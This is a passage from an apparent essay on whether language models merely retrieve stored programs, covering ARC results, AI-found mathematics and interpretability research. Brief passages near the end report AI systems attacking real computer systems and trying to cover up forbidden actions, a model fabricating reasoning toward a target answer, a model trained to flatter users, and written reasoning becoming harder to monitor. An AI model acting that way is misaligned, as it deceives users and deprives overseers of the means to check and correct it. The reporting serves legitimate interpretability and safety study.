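The idea of a store of programs owes much to Chollet's *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, a blog post from October 2023. Chollet starts with word2vec, a small network that Mikolov and colleagues built at Google in 2013. It gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that we can treat as a position in space, and training moves words that often occur together closer to each other. The network could then do a kind of arithmetic that nobody had trained it to do:

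$$V(\text{king}) - V(\text{man}) + V(\text{woman}) \approx V(\text{queen})$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector has only two numbers, one for rank and one for gender. Let "man" be (0.1, 0.2), "woman" (0.1, 0.8), "king" (0.9, 0.2) and "queen" (0.9, 0.8). Subtracting "man" from "woman" leaves (0, 0.6), and adding this to "king" gives (0.9, 0.8), which is "queen". The same difference turns other male nouns into female ones, and another vector turns singular nouns into plurals.

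Language models also represent tokens as vectors. Chollet describes each layer as replacing a token's vector with a mixture of the vectors around it, weighted toward those already similar to it. He concludes that a small move in the resulting space changes the meaning only slightly, and that a point halfway between two others has a meaning between theirs.

The gender vector is a simple function, since it adds the same numbers to every word's vector. A model with dozens of layers can learn far more complicated functions from vectors to vectors, such as one that rewrites a poem in the style of Shakespeare. Chollet calls these functions vector programs and thinks a model learns millions of them as a by-product of predicting text.

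A prompt then works like a database query. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the instruction to rewrite in someone's style is the key that locates a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. "Lyrically rephrase this text" leads to a nearby program that behaves almost the same way. A prompt can also lead to a point between familiar programs. For example, a request for a will in the form of a nursery rhyme might land between legal drafting and children's verse. On Chollet's account, people can therefore get more out of the store than went into it, although some of what they get will be wrong or meaningless.

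Chollet calls the comparison "only a mental model" and gives no evidence for the figure of millions of programs. He also describes the programs as "highly non-linear functions", quite unlike the step-by-step code that programmers write, which counts against the claim that people can read them.

### One picture, two verdicts

Chollet concludes that the model doesn't understand requests and is "merely going to fetch the program that your prompt points to". His evidence is that the model's performance depends on wording. "Rewrite" and "rephrase" convey the same information about a task, so a system that understood the request would do equally well with either. Instead, people have to search for the prompt that works best by trying many, much as the engineer in Chollet's older example had to do the thinking behind the code.

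Sensitivity to wording is weaker evidence than it looks. A student may solve a problem only after a reminder to work step by step, and nobody infers that the student understands nothing. The sensitivity shows that a system is unreliable at working out what people want, though it may still often succeed.

A defender of the program view could accept all of Chollet's account and call it a description of a mind. Branwen thinks a mind is made up of special cases, which sound much like Chollet's millions of vector programs. The two could agree about every program in a model and still disagree about whether a stock of good programs amounts to intelligence.

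Whether a model *only* retrieves, however, is a factual question that evidence can settle. Block's table only retrieves, because it never returns a reply that its programmers didn't record. Chollet's store does more, because a program that lies between two familiar ones isn't a separate entry before the prompt, so the network has to compute something to produce it.

### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is the most obvious evidence that language models do more than retrieve. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet said that a language model in use is mostly frozen and "not actually learning anything on the fly". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that current models do "at least some useful learning" from their prompts. Frozen weights don't rule out learning, since even Chollet's skill programs have a working memory. The numbers passing through the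 network still change with every token, and researchers have evidence that models use them to track a changing situation.

Someone who thinks models only retrieve stored programs could answer that the examples in a prompt just make the lookup key longer. Suppose a model stores a million programs, and each example happens to fit one wrong program in a thousand. Three examples will then nearly always single out the right program, so the model will seem to have learned a rule when it has only found one it already stored.

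A task might require running three of the stored programs in a row, in a combination that never occurred in training. There are 10¹⁸ possible chains. Seven examples contain enough information to identify the right one, but checking every chain would take too much computation. The model therefore has to narrow the search to likely chains, and a system that does this well is doing more than retrieving stored programs.

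Chollet said something close to this later in the same interview, when he placed program search and language models on one spectrum. At one end, a system combines a few basic programs in very deep ways. At the other, it memorizes an enormous number of programs and does "very shallow search". If that's right, he and Greenblatt disagree mainly about how much search a model can do from its prompt, and Chollet's objection is much weaker than the claim that a model learns nothing.

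### Chollet's revision after o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It solved most of Chollet's grid puzzles, which earlier language models had failed to solve. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet credited it with an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family". He wrote that handling new tasks requires a stock of reusable programs and the ability to recombine them into a new program for each task. In his view, language models had long had the programs, and o3 added the ability to recombine them.

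Chollet guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, each of which describes the steps of a solution in ordinary language, and carries out the steps. The written reasoning would then itself be a program. The underlying language model would guide the search toward promising steps. Chollet compared this with the way AlphaZero searches through chess moves, and it reminded the programmer Simon Willison of a brute-force chess computer. Such a search would explain why a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens and cost thousands of dollars.

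Chollet admitted he was speculating, and other researchers were sceptical. *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes Nat McAleese of OpenAI, who called o3's predecessor o1 "just an LLM trained with RL" (reinforcement learning). He said o3 took the same training further. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought o1 and o3 might each be a single language model producing one text.

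How the search is done matters for Chollet's distinction between intelligence and its products. If a separate program kept a list of alternatives and chose among them, we could call the language model the store and credit the intelligence to the searcher. But if the model writes down an idea, detects a mistake and tries another, then searching is one of the skills that training put into the weights, and the model is both the store and the searcher.

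### Stored programs and written ones

*Reasoning Models are Stored Program Computers* argues, by analogy with the history of computers, that Chollet's word "program" was too generous for the models of the time. Early calculators could do only the computations built into them. Operators of ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s, could make it run different computations by rewiring it. Later computers kept programs in the same memory as data. The paper compares early language models to ENIAC, with prompts playing the role of the wires. These models contained many useful operations, such as translating and summarizing, but struggled with anything that took more than one logical step. Reinforcement learning then stored whole chains of operations in the weights. It also made models more likely to write words such as "wait" and "however", which tend to set off a check of earlier work, somewhat as "if"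 and "else" direct an ordinary program.

The essay adds that during this training a model rarely samples a token outside its five or ten most likely candidates, and concludes that the training produces new combinations of behaviour but no new behaviour. This is less of a limit than it sounds, because ten candidates at each step allow 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Mathematical proofs also combine familiar steps, and some take centuries to find.

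A more serious difference from a stored-program computer is that a model can't change its own weights in use, so it can't add to the store. But it can write programs outside its weights. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models play unfamiliar games without telling them the rules or the goal. With its weights fixed, each model wrote its theory of the game as a working program, tested it against what had happened so far, corrected it, and used it to plan.

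OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did something similar, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For a maze game with guards and patrols, it began with a program for navigation and later added programs for combat, for the patrols' movements, and for comparing its predictions with what it saw. When it had no tools for running code, it kept notes in its own algebraic shorthand, in which "14+=(59,11)" recorded the location of the control that lengthened part of a mechanism.

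Like Chollet's engineer, these models studied an unfamiliar task and wrote a program for it. People helped by designing the software that let the models run and test code, but it would still be odd to describe the result as fetching a stored program. People can read the programs the models wrote fairly easily, though the programs in the weights that produced them may be unreadable.

### An algorithm that nobody had written down

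People designed the games, and the training data might contain similar ones. An unsolved mathematical problem is a better test of whether a model is only retrieving, because there is no known solution to retrieve.

One such problem was about satisfiability, which Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes as finding out whether some choice of true or false for each of $n$ variables makes a logical expression true. In the version called 3-SAT, the expression is a list of conditions such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$", each with up to three variables, and all of them must hold. Trying every possibility takes up to $2^n$ attempts. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any method for solving 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ greater than 0.

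Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis. Here $o(n)$ means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of $n$, such as $\sqrt{n}$, which is only 100 for 10,000 variables. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October 2026, after writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The result also has a formal version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs.

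The model can't have retrieved this algorithm from its training data, because nobody had published one and many researchers had based work on the assumption that none existed. For example, Backurs and Indyk, whom Anthropic cites, proved that a standard way of comparing two texts can't be made much faster unless a stronger version of the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's 92 references also include work on tensors and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. The algorithm evidently draws on a lot of known mathematics, but retrieving known programs one at a time would not have produced it.

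In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that when a model's argument seems clever, a closer look often turns up precedents, but that much perfectly good human mathematics also combines existing knowledge and techniques. If combining known ideas counts as "retrieval", then mathematicians also spend much of their time retrieving, and the word no longer distinguishes them from the models.

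A more specific suspicion is that models succeed by trying huge numbers of examples until one disproves a conjecture. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, observed in August that nearly all the most famous problems models had solved had been solved by counterexamples, though he noted that models could also prove difficult theorems. Counterexamples looked less typical two months later, when OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 counterexamples among the 372.

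The model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten problems, and Leech and colleagues estimate that each success took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. In August Anthropic described how a research version of Claude found a new bound in the theory of the Riemann zeta function. Its first 650 ideas failed. An employee who isn't a mathematician asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of scripts, ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. This looks like the search that Chollet thought he saw in o3, not like a database query.

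### Discovery and efficient learning

A model that makes discoveries may still learn inefficiently. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which counts against them on the learning view. To judge how efficiently the model arrived at the 3-SAT algorithm, we would have to know how much of the solution its weights already contained.

Even then, Chollet's formula would not capture most of the achievement, because it does not count computation. A short program could find such an algorithm by searching through all possible formal proofs, but this would take an extremely long time, whereas the model needed only 14 million tokens.

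A system can make discoveries yet be slow to learn new tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, yet did badly at puzzle games that people can learn by playing. The test software was part of the problem, and the model did much better once it could keep its earlier reasoning. By September, GPT-6 Astra, with similar help, needed fewer moves than the median human player on nearly every level. The weakness in July was real under those conditions, but it was a poor predictor of what language models would be able to learn.

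Chollet's criticism has changed along with the models. In the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, "has plateaued on true generalization". This fits his view that o3's advance came from what the model did while solving a task. That December, his foundation, ARC Prize (2025), went further and declared that, in terms of information theory, "refinement is intelligence", where refinement means repeatedly improving a candidate solution.

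Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the foundation's latest position, dated 4 December 2026, that AI can now exhaustively work through open problems once someone has stated them formally. The foundation will next test for an "invention gap", using tasks that require genuinely new ideas. On this account, language models search very well but may not invent. This is very different from the claim that they merely fetch programs, and it is easier to defend.

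A model can't literally search "exhaustively", though. With ten options at each step, a search has 10²⁰ branches after 20 steps, so 14 million tokens would cover almost none of them. A model that succeeds must be good at guessing where to look, and that is a large part of what people mean by having ideas. In the blog post *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) credits the 372 papers with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians have yet to understand.

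Gowers has suggested a stricter sign of human-level mathematics: methods that are new and surprising but seem natural in hindsight. Only people who understand the methods can apply it. The website that published the 3-SAT paper labels its text as primarily AI-generated and lists "human understanding" as "some parts".

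## What researchers have found inside language models

Researchers can't tell whether a language model contains separate programs just by prompting it, so they have to examine the computation between the prompt and the answer. They can inspect the model's weights and the numbers that pass from layer to layer, called activations. Within each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, while neurons respond to patterns in a single token's activations and add to them. To find out what a head or a neuron does, researchers intervene on it and check whether the output changes as they expected.

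### Early results on small networks

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm of a one-layer network that they had trained to add numbers modulo 113. This is clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2, and on a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7. The network turned each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and added the angles using an identity from school trigonometry:

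$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers, and $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$. The network then scored every candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. With $w = 2\pi/113$ alone, the answers on either side of the correct one would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network added the scores for five different values of $w$, which separates the correct answer more clearly because no wrong answer scores high on all five.

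Nobody programmed this method. Early in training the network had only memorized the sums in its training data, and the algorithm formed gradually afterwards. The same network went from something like a table to a program that could solve sums that weren't in that data.

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, worked out how another small network added six-digit numbers. They copied its weights into a larger network, which they then trained on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger network learned to do both, and used the copied part for each. This is good evidence that a learned program can work as a module, but the original network had only one task, so the result doesn't show whether a model with thousands of tasks keeps them separate.

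Later in 2023, Eric Todd and colleagues found some separation in general language models, including GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. They gave a model many prompts with examples of one task, such as pairs of opposites, and averaged the outputs of a few attention heads into a list of numbers they called a function vector. When they added the vector for opposites to the activations for a prompt without examples, the model tended to give the opposite of the word in the prompt. This fits Chollet's picture of prompts that point to vector programs. But a function vector only selects the task, and the weights that turn "small" into "large" are elsewhere in the network. Finding the vector doesn't show how those weights do it.

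### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced whole calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Many of the model's neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate them. This network has 30 million units called features. Only a few are active at once, and many respond to something recognizable, such as the city of Dallas or a number ending in 6. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which others and removed the weak connections. The graph describes the imitation, so they tested it by suppressing or boosting features in Claude itself.

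To study addition, researchers ran Claude on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. They found that Claude works out 36 + 59 along two paths at the same time.

| Path | Features for one number | Features for the pair | Features for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough size | adding something near 57 | something near 36 plus something near 60 | near 92 |
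| Last digit | adding something that ends in 9 | a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | ends in 5 |

The paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The last-digit path relies on a memorized table of single-digit sums, which most people also use, but no step in this account corresponds to carrying the 1.

The "6 plus 9" features were also active in text that contained no arithmetic problems. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was probably 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.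 Only the last digit changed, as expected if a separate part of the network handles last digits.

Claude also uses the result of a sum as a step in a longer calculation. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for "4 + 5" make 9 a more likely answer, but other features respond to the form of the expression and help turn the 9 into 27. Programmers would call the addition features a subroutine, a piece of code that many programs can use. Lindsey and colleagues could not explain how Claude recognizes that a citation requires addition.

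### Whether many partial rules make a program

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in four open models, including the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. They found a small set of neurons that each follow a simple rule, such as making certain answers more likely when one of the numbers lies in a certain range. No single rule determines the sum, but together the rules make the right answer the most likely one.

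This account is close to what Lindsey and colleagues found, although the two sound like opposites. The rough-size path in Claude also consists of features that each cover a range, and neither account includes the column-by-column method that children learn. They differ mainly in how much order they describe among the rules.

A bag of heuristics is still a program in the ordinary sense. It matters more how far such a program generalizes, and a simplified version of Claude's method gives some idea. Suppose a program knows the last digit of $a + b$ and has a rough estimate $e$ of the sum. It picks the number closest to $e$ with the right last digit, which is always correct if

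$$|e - (a+b)| < 5$$

Rounding both numbers to the nearest ten is too crude. For 36 + 59 it gives 40 + 60 = 100, which is equally far from 95 and 105. Rounding to the nearest five always works, because each number is then off by at most 2 and the sum by at most 4. The program needs one table with 441 entries for the sums of rounded numbers (21 possible values for each) and another with 100 entries for the last digits. A full table of sums of two-digit numbers would need 10,000 entries.

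So the program is much smaller than a table and answers many sums that were never stored. For three-digit numbers, however, the table of rounded sums grows to 40,401 entries, and each further digit multiplies it by about 100. The school method needs the same 100 single-digit sums at any length. By Choi's standard, then, the simplified program would not know addition. This growth doesn't limit what the model can do, because Claude's real features overlap and vary in width, and a model can add long numbers by writing out its work one column at a time. But it does mean that a perfect score on two-digit sums is weak evidence of which kind of program produced it.

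### Steps that researchers can swap

Other cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku look more like programs with separate steps. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorized the sentence, or it could get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both a shortcut and the two-step route. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The second step had used the substituted state to produce the right capital, which memorization of the original sentence could not explain.

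The researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot". The operation, the word and the language are therefore at least partly separate, and the researchers note that the features for "opposite" can be understood as a function vector. But the swap from opposites to synonyms worked only at about four times the features' normal strength, whereas a programmer can replace one function with another without any such adjustment.

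The researchers found evidence of planning in a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the end of the first line, and the next line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found planning features in only about half the poems they examined. The imitation network may have missed them in the rest, or the model may not always plan.

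### Splitting the weights into parts

Features describe what a model's activations contain, but not how its weights perform the computation. Parameter decomposition, a family of methods developed since 2025, tries to split the weights into mechanisms. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights that they had trained on ordinary text.

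A layer multiplies its incoming activations by grids of weights called matrices. The method writes each matrix $W$ as a sum of very simple matrices:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece $c$ measures how strongly the activations match the pattern $v_c$ and adds that multiple of the pattern $u_c$ to the output. For example, if $v_c$ is (1, 0) and $u_c$ is (0, 2), the input (3, 5) matches $v_c$ with strength 3 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 3, so the piece adds 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6) to the output. In a language model, $v_c$ might represent an unclosed bracket and $u_c$ the prediction of a closing one.

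A matrix like this can be split in infinitely many ways. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four conditions for a good split. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each piece must be as simple as possible, and each input must use as few pieces as possible. Removing any combination of the pieces that an input doesn't use must also leave the output unchanged.

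Removing all the supposedly idle pieces at once would be too easy a test, because their effects can cancel out. If one piece adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the result. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained their split against an adversary, a procedure that searches for the most damaging way to remove supposedly idle pieces.

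The researchers found about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needs an average of 205 of them for any one token. When they gave the method between half and four times its usual capacity, the number in use hardly changed. In the feature-based methods they tested for comparison, the number of features grew roughly in proportion to capacity. This is some of the best evidence that a language model has parts of its own, because the number of parts found hardly depends on the method's capacity.

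However, the parts do not form separate programs. In one example, after an opening angle bracket, the letter u, a comma and the letter v, the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. Attention in layer 1 carries information about the opening bracket forward, and attention in layer 2 partly uses it to look for an opening bracket again. Without layer 2's contribution, the probability of the closing angle bracket falls to 0.02 and that of a closing round bracket rises from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicts a bracket but often the wrong kind.

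Two of the pieces in this circuit make the model attend to recent tokens in general. They are active on 96.7% and 99.8% of all tokens, so they must also take part in nearly everything else the model does. If "close the bracket" is a program, it shares much of its code with the others. Deleting it without damaging them would be difficult, and the number of programs in the model would depend largely on how one chose to count them.

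The circuit is also bigger than it first appeared. A lenient test left only 14 pieces, but the explanation based on them failed completely against the adversary. The stricter test left 162 pieces for a similar prediction, that of a closing bracket directly after the u.

As a further check, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the model by hand. They changed the output of a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", the surprised face. The edit worked, and it required knowing what the piece responds to. But a small conventional add-on they trained on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, so understanding the piece did not yet give them better control than ordinary training.

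Their decomposition is also less faithful than the examples suggest. When predicting text, the original model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, and the decomposed model does almost as well with all its pieces in place. When the researchers kept only the pieces that the method rated as important, the number rose to between 19 and 21, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. The explanation therefore misses most of the ability that the model gained during the rest of its training. A longer adversarial search also breaks the decomposed model completely, though Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a faithful explanation should withstand every possible attack.

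In July 2026, *Targeted Recovery* still gave this network, which has 28 million weights outside its vocabulary tables, as the scale that parameter decomposition had reached. It introduces a version that saves computation by recovering only the mechanisms for a chosen kind of text. *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) proposes another version meant for larger models. A model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, is about 120 times as large as the network Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

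### Reading larger models

The boldest claims about large models in late 2026 concern single neurons. Researchers had mostly given up on interpreting neurons individually because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks have fewer neurons than concepts to represent, so they pack unrelated concepts together wherever they don't interfere.

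In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was a misreading. Researchers had been able to interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model. Cammarata blames the model's architecture and weak tools, and reports that with later improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. As a working hypothesis, Cammarata extends the claim to most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this hypothesis with tests of whether short descriptions of neurons can predict when they fire.

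Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The mixture makes sense because the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Individual facts are spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

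If these results hold up, people can read the individual instructions in a large model but are still far from reading its programs. Llama 3.1 8B has about 460,000 such neurons, and a list of what each one does would be like a computer program with its lines in random order and no record of which lines call which.

Some newer tools read intermediate results instead. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that translates the activations in a model's middle layers into the concepts they represent. It is better than earlier versions at finding the values a model uses partway through its reasoning. These values are like the partial products on a clerk's scratch paper. They can reveal a mistake, but several methods could have produced the same 92 and 230.

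A machine may be able to read weights that people can't. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks. Without any tools, it recognized that a network with 17,253 weights had learned to play the video game Breakout. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, reviewed all eight of their experiments and found the evidence uneven. Astra named the right game for four networks out of four, but the games used simple grids that revealed a lot about which game it was. For example, the weights for the player's piece lay along the bottom row, where Breakout has its paddle.

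In a test that Maier considers stronger, Takehi and colleagues had Astra examine three small language models with their first and last layers removed. Astra identified exactly the attention heads that copy earlier text, though it used a technique that human researchers had already published. When they asked it to tell from the weights alone which model had learned to flatter its users, it failed all four times.

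Astra was better at writing weights than at interpreting them. In one reply, it produced a Breakout-playing network that scored 517 points on average, compared with 25 for a network that Takehi and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning. Astra had designed a short program that works out where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then translated it into weights. This shows that a network's weights can hold a program people understand, but it doesn't make the programs that training produces any easier to interpret.

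The most widely discussed experiment involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tends to get stuck repeating itself. Astra traced the loops to a pattern in the activations and changed 0.016% of the weights to remove it. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. As Maier notes, this removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that Astra wrote Python programs to make the repair rather than simply looking at the numbers. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (2026), by a group at the University of California, San Diego, describes the edit as a special case of activation steering, a known method of pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction. Astra had found a fault and a way round it, which is useful, but the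 experiment did not explain how Qwen does mathematics.

None of these results recovers a complete algorithm from a large model, as Nanda and colleagues did for their small one.

### How much the explanations cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say even their published examples, which were successes, capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's blog post about the same research, says "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

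The graphs take as given which earlier tokens the attention heads attend to, and don't explain why. In the French version of the question about "small", the features for "opposite" seem to lead to "large" by changing what some heads attend to, so the graph leaves out the most interesting step. The imitation network also doesn't reproduce Claude's activations exactly, so the researchers add the differences to the graph as error terms, which nobody can interpret.

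Explanations also don't carry over reliably from one prompt to the next. The English, French and Chinese questions mean the same thing, and 20 of the 27 features that seemed independent of language were active for all three. But only 10 were important enough to appear in all three graphs. "The opposites program" would therefore be a misleading name for the graph of one prompt, because the graph changes with the language of the question.

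Partial readings can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons selected for their function generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also used the neurons to help test "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and found that most of those they tested seem only to hide it.

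Interpretability is therefore a matter of degree. People can read many of the parts in a language model and follow some of the paths between them. On current evidence, they can't read the programs well enough to work out what will happen on an input nobody has tried, as a programmer can with code.

### The model's own account

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had done the addition. Its answer described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same two paths as before.

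Claude can misdescribe how it adds without being deceptive. It learned to add because correct sums made its training text easier to predict, and it learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying the 1. Nothing in this training required the explanation to match the method, so the explanation isn't evidence of which program ran, even though it correctly describes a program that would have given the same answer.

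Written reasoning is more plausibly part of the computation, but it can also be misleading. In another example from *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Claude started from the number a calculation was supposed to reach and then found steps that led to it.

Newer models also leave more of their reasoning unwritten. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning in their activations, people who want to know how a model reached an answer will depend more on the methods that explained a quarter of the prompts in 2025.

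Anthropic's team used to aim to understand neural networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Lindsey writes that its priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months and towards describing models at other levels of detail. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Nanda, who had recovered the algorithm for clock arithmetic, co-wrote that paper.

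These decisions are only weak evidence that full decomposition is impossible. Lindsey's reasons are largely about urgency, and they include incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To investigate such an incident, the team needs to learn what led the model to act as it did on that occasion, and reading a small part of the computation may be enough.

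## How each definition would measure general intelligence

Suppose three candidates can each answer any multiplication of two-digit numbers. One has a stored table of products up to 99 × 99. Another follows written instructions for long multiplication. The third is a pupil who worked out the method from 40 examples. Each of the three definitions of intelligence would require a different exam.

An examiner who holds the success view sets a wide range of further problems and counts the correct answers, so the result depends on which problems the examiner picks. If the examiner draws both numbers at random from 0 to 99,999, the table contains the answer to about one problem in a million. If the examiner first picks the length of each number at random, from one to five digits, the table scores 16%. The examiner would also have to add map reading, draughts and thousands of other tasks, and decide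 how much each counts.

On the learning view, the exam has to cover something the candidates don't know yet, so the examiner invents an operation: 2 ★ 3 = 8, 4 ★ 5 = 24 and 3 ★ 7 = 24. The rule is to multiply the first number by one more than the second, so 6 ★ 2 is 18. The fewer examples a candidate needs, the better its score. The page of instructions never learns the rule, however many examples it gets. The examiner must also make sure no candidate has practised on similar puzzles.

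If intelligence is defined by the programs a system computes, the examiner can test multiplication alone, using numbers with more and more digits. A table of two-digit products fails at three digits, while instructions for multiplying work at any length. The examiner would also want to inspect how each candidate gets its answers, because a bigger table would pass a test with longer numbers.

### A battery of ten abilities

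Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many call whatever accounts for this pattern general intelligence, or *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that AI researchers have mostly debated artificial general intelligence (AGI) without consulting this literature. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is an exception. It defines an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and capable at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. Its battery of tests, adapted from human ones, measures ten abilities, each worth 10 points.

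| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing memories because neither retained anything from one session to the next. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to treating memory storage as one item in ten. A system with 90% for speed and nothing for memory storage would get 9 points for the two, and Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. If we multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root instead of adding them, GPT-5's total would be 0. That seems too harsh for a model that does well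 at mathematics and reading, but we can't tell from the theory of human abilities behind the battery which way of combining the scores is right.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the battery highly because it specifies exactly whom machines are compared with. It also notes that the battery doesn't test the ability to act independently, and that the definition doesn't settle whether answering on request is enough.

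### Whether one number can rank minds

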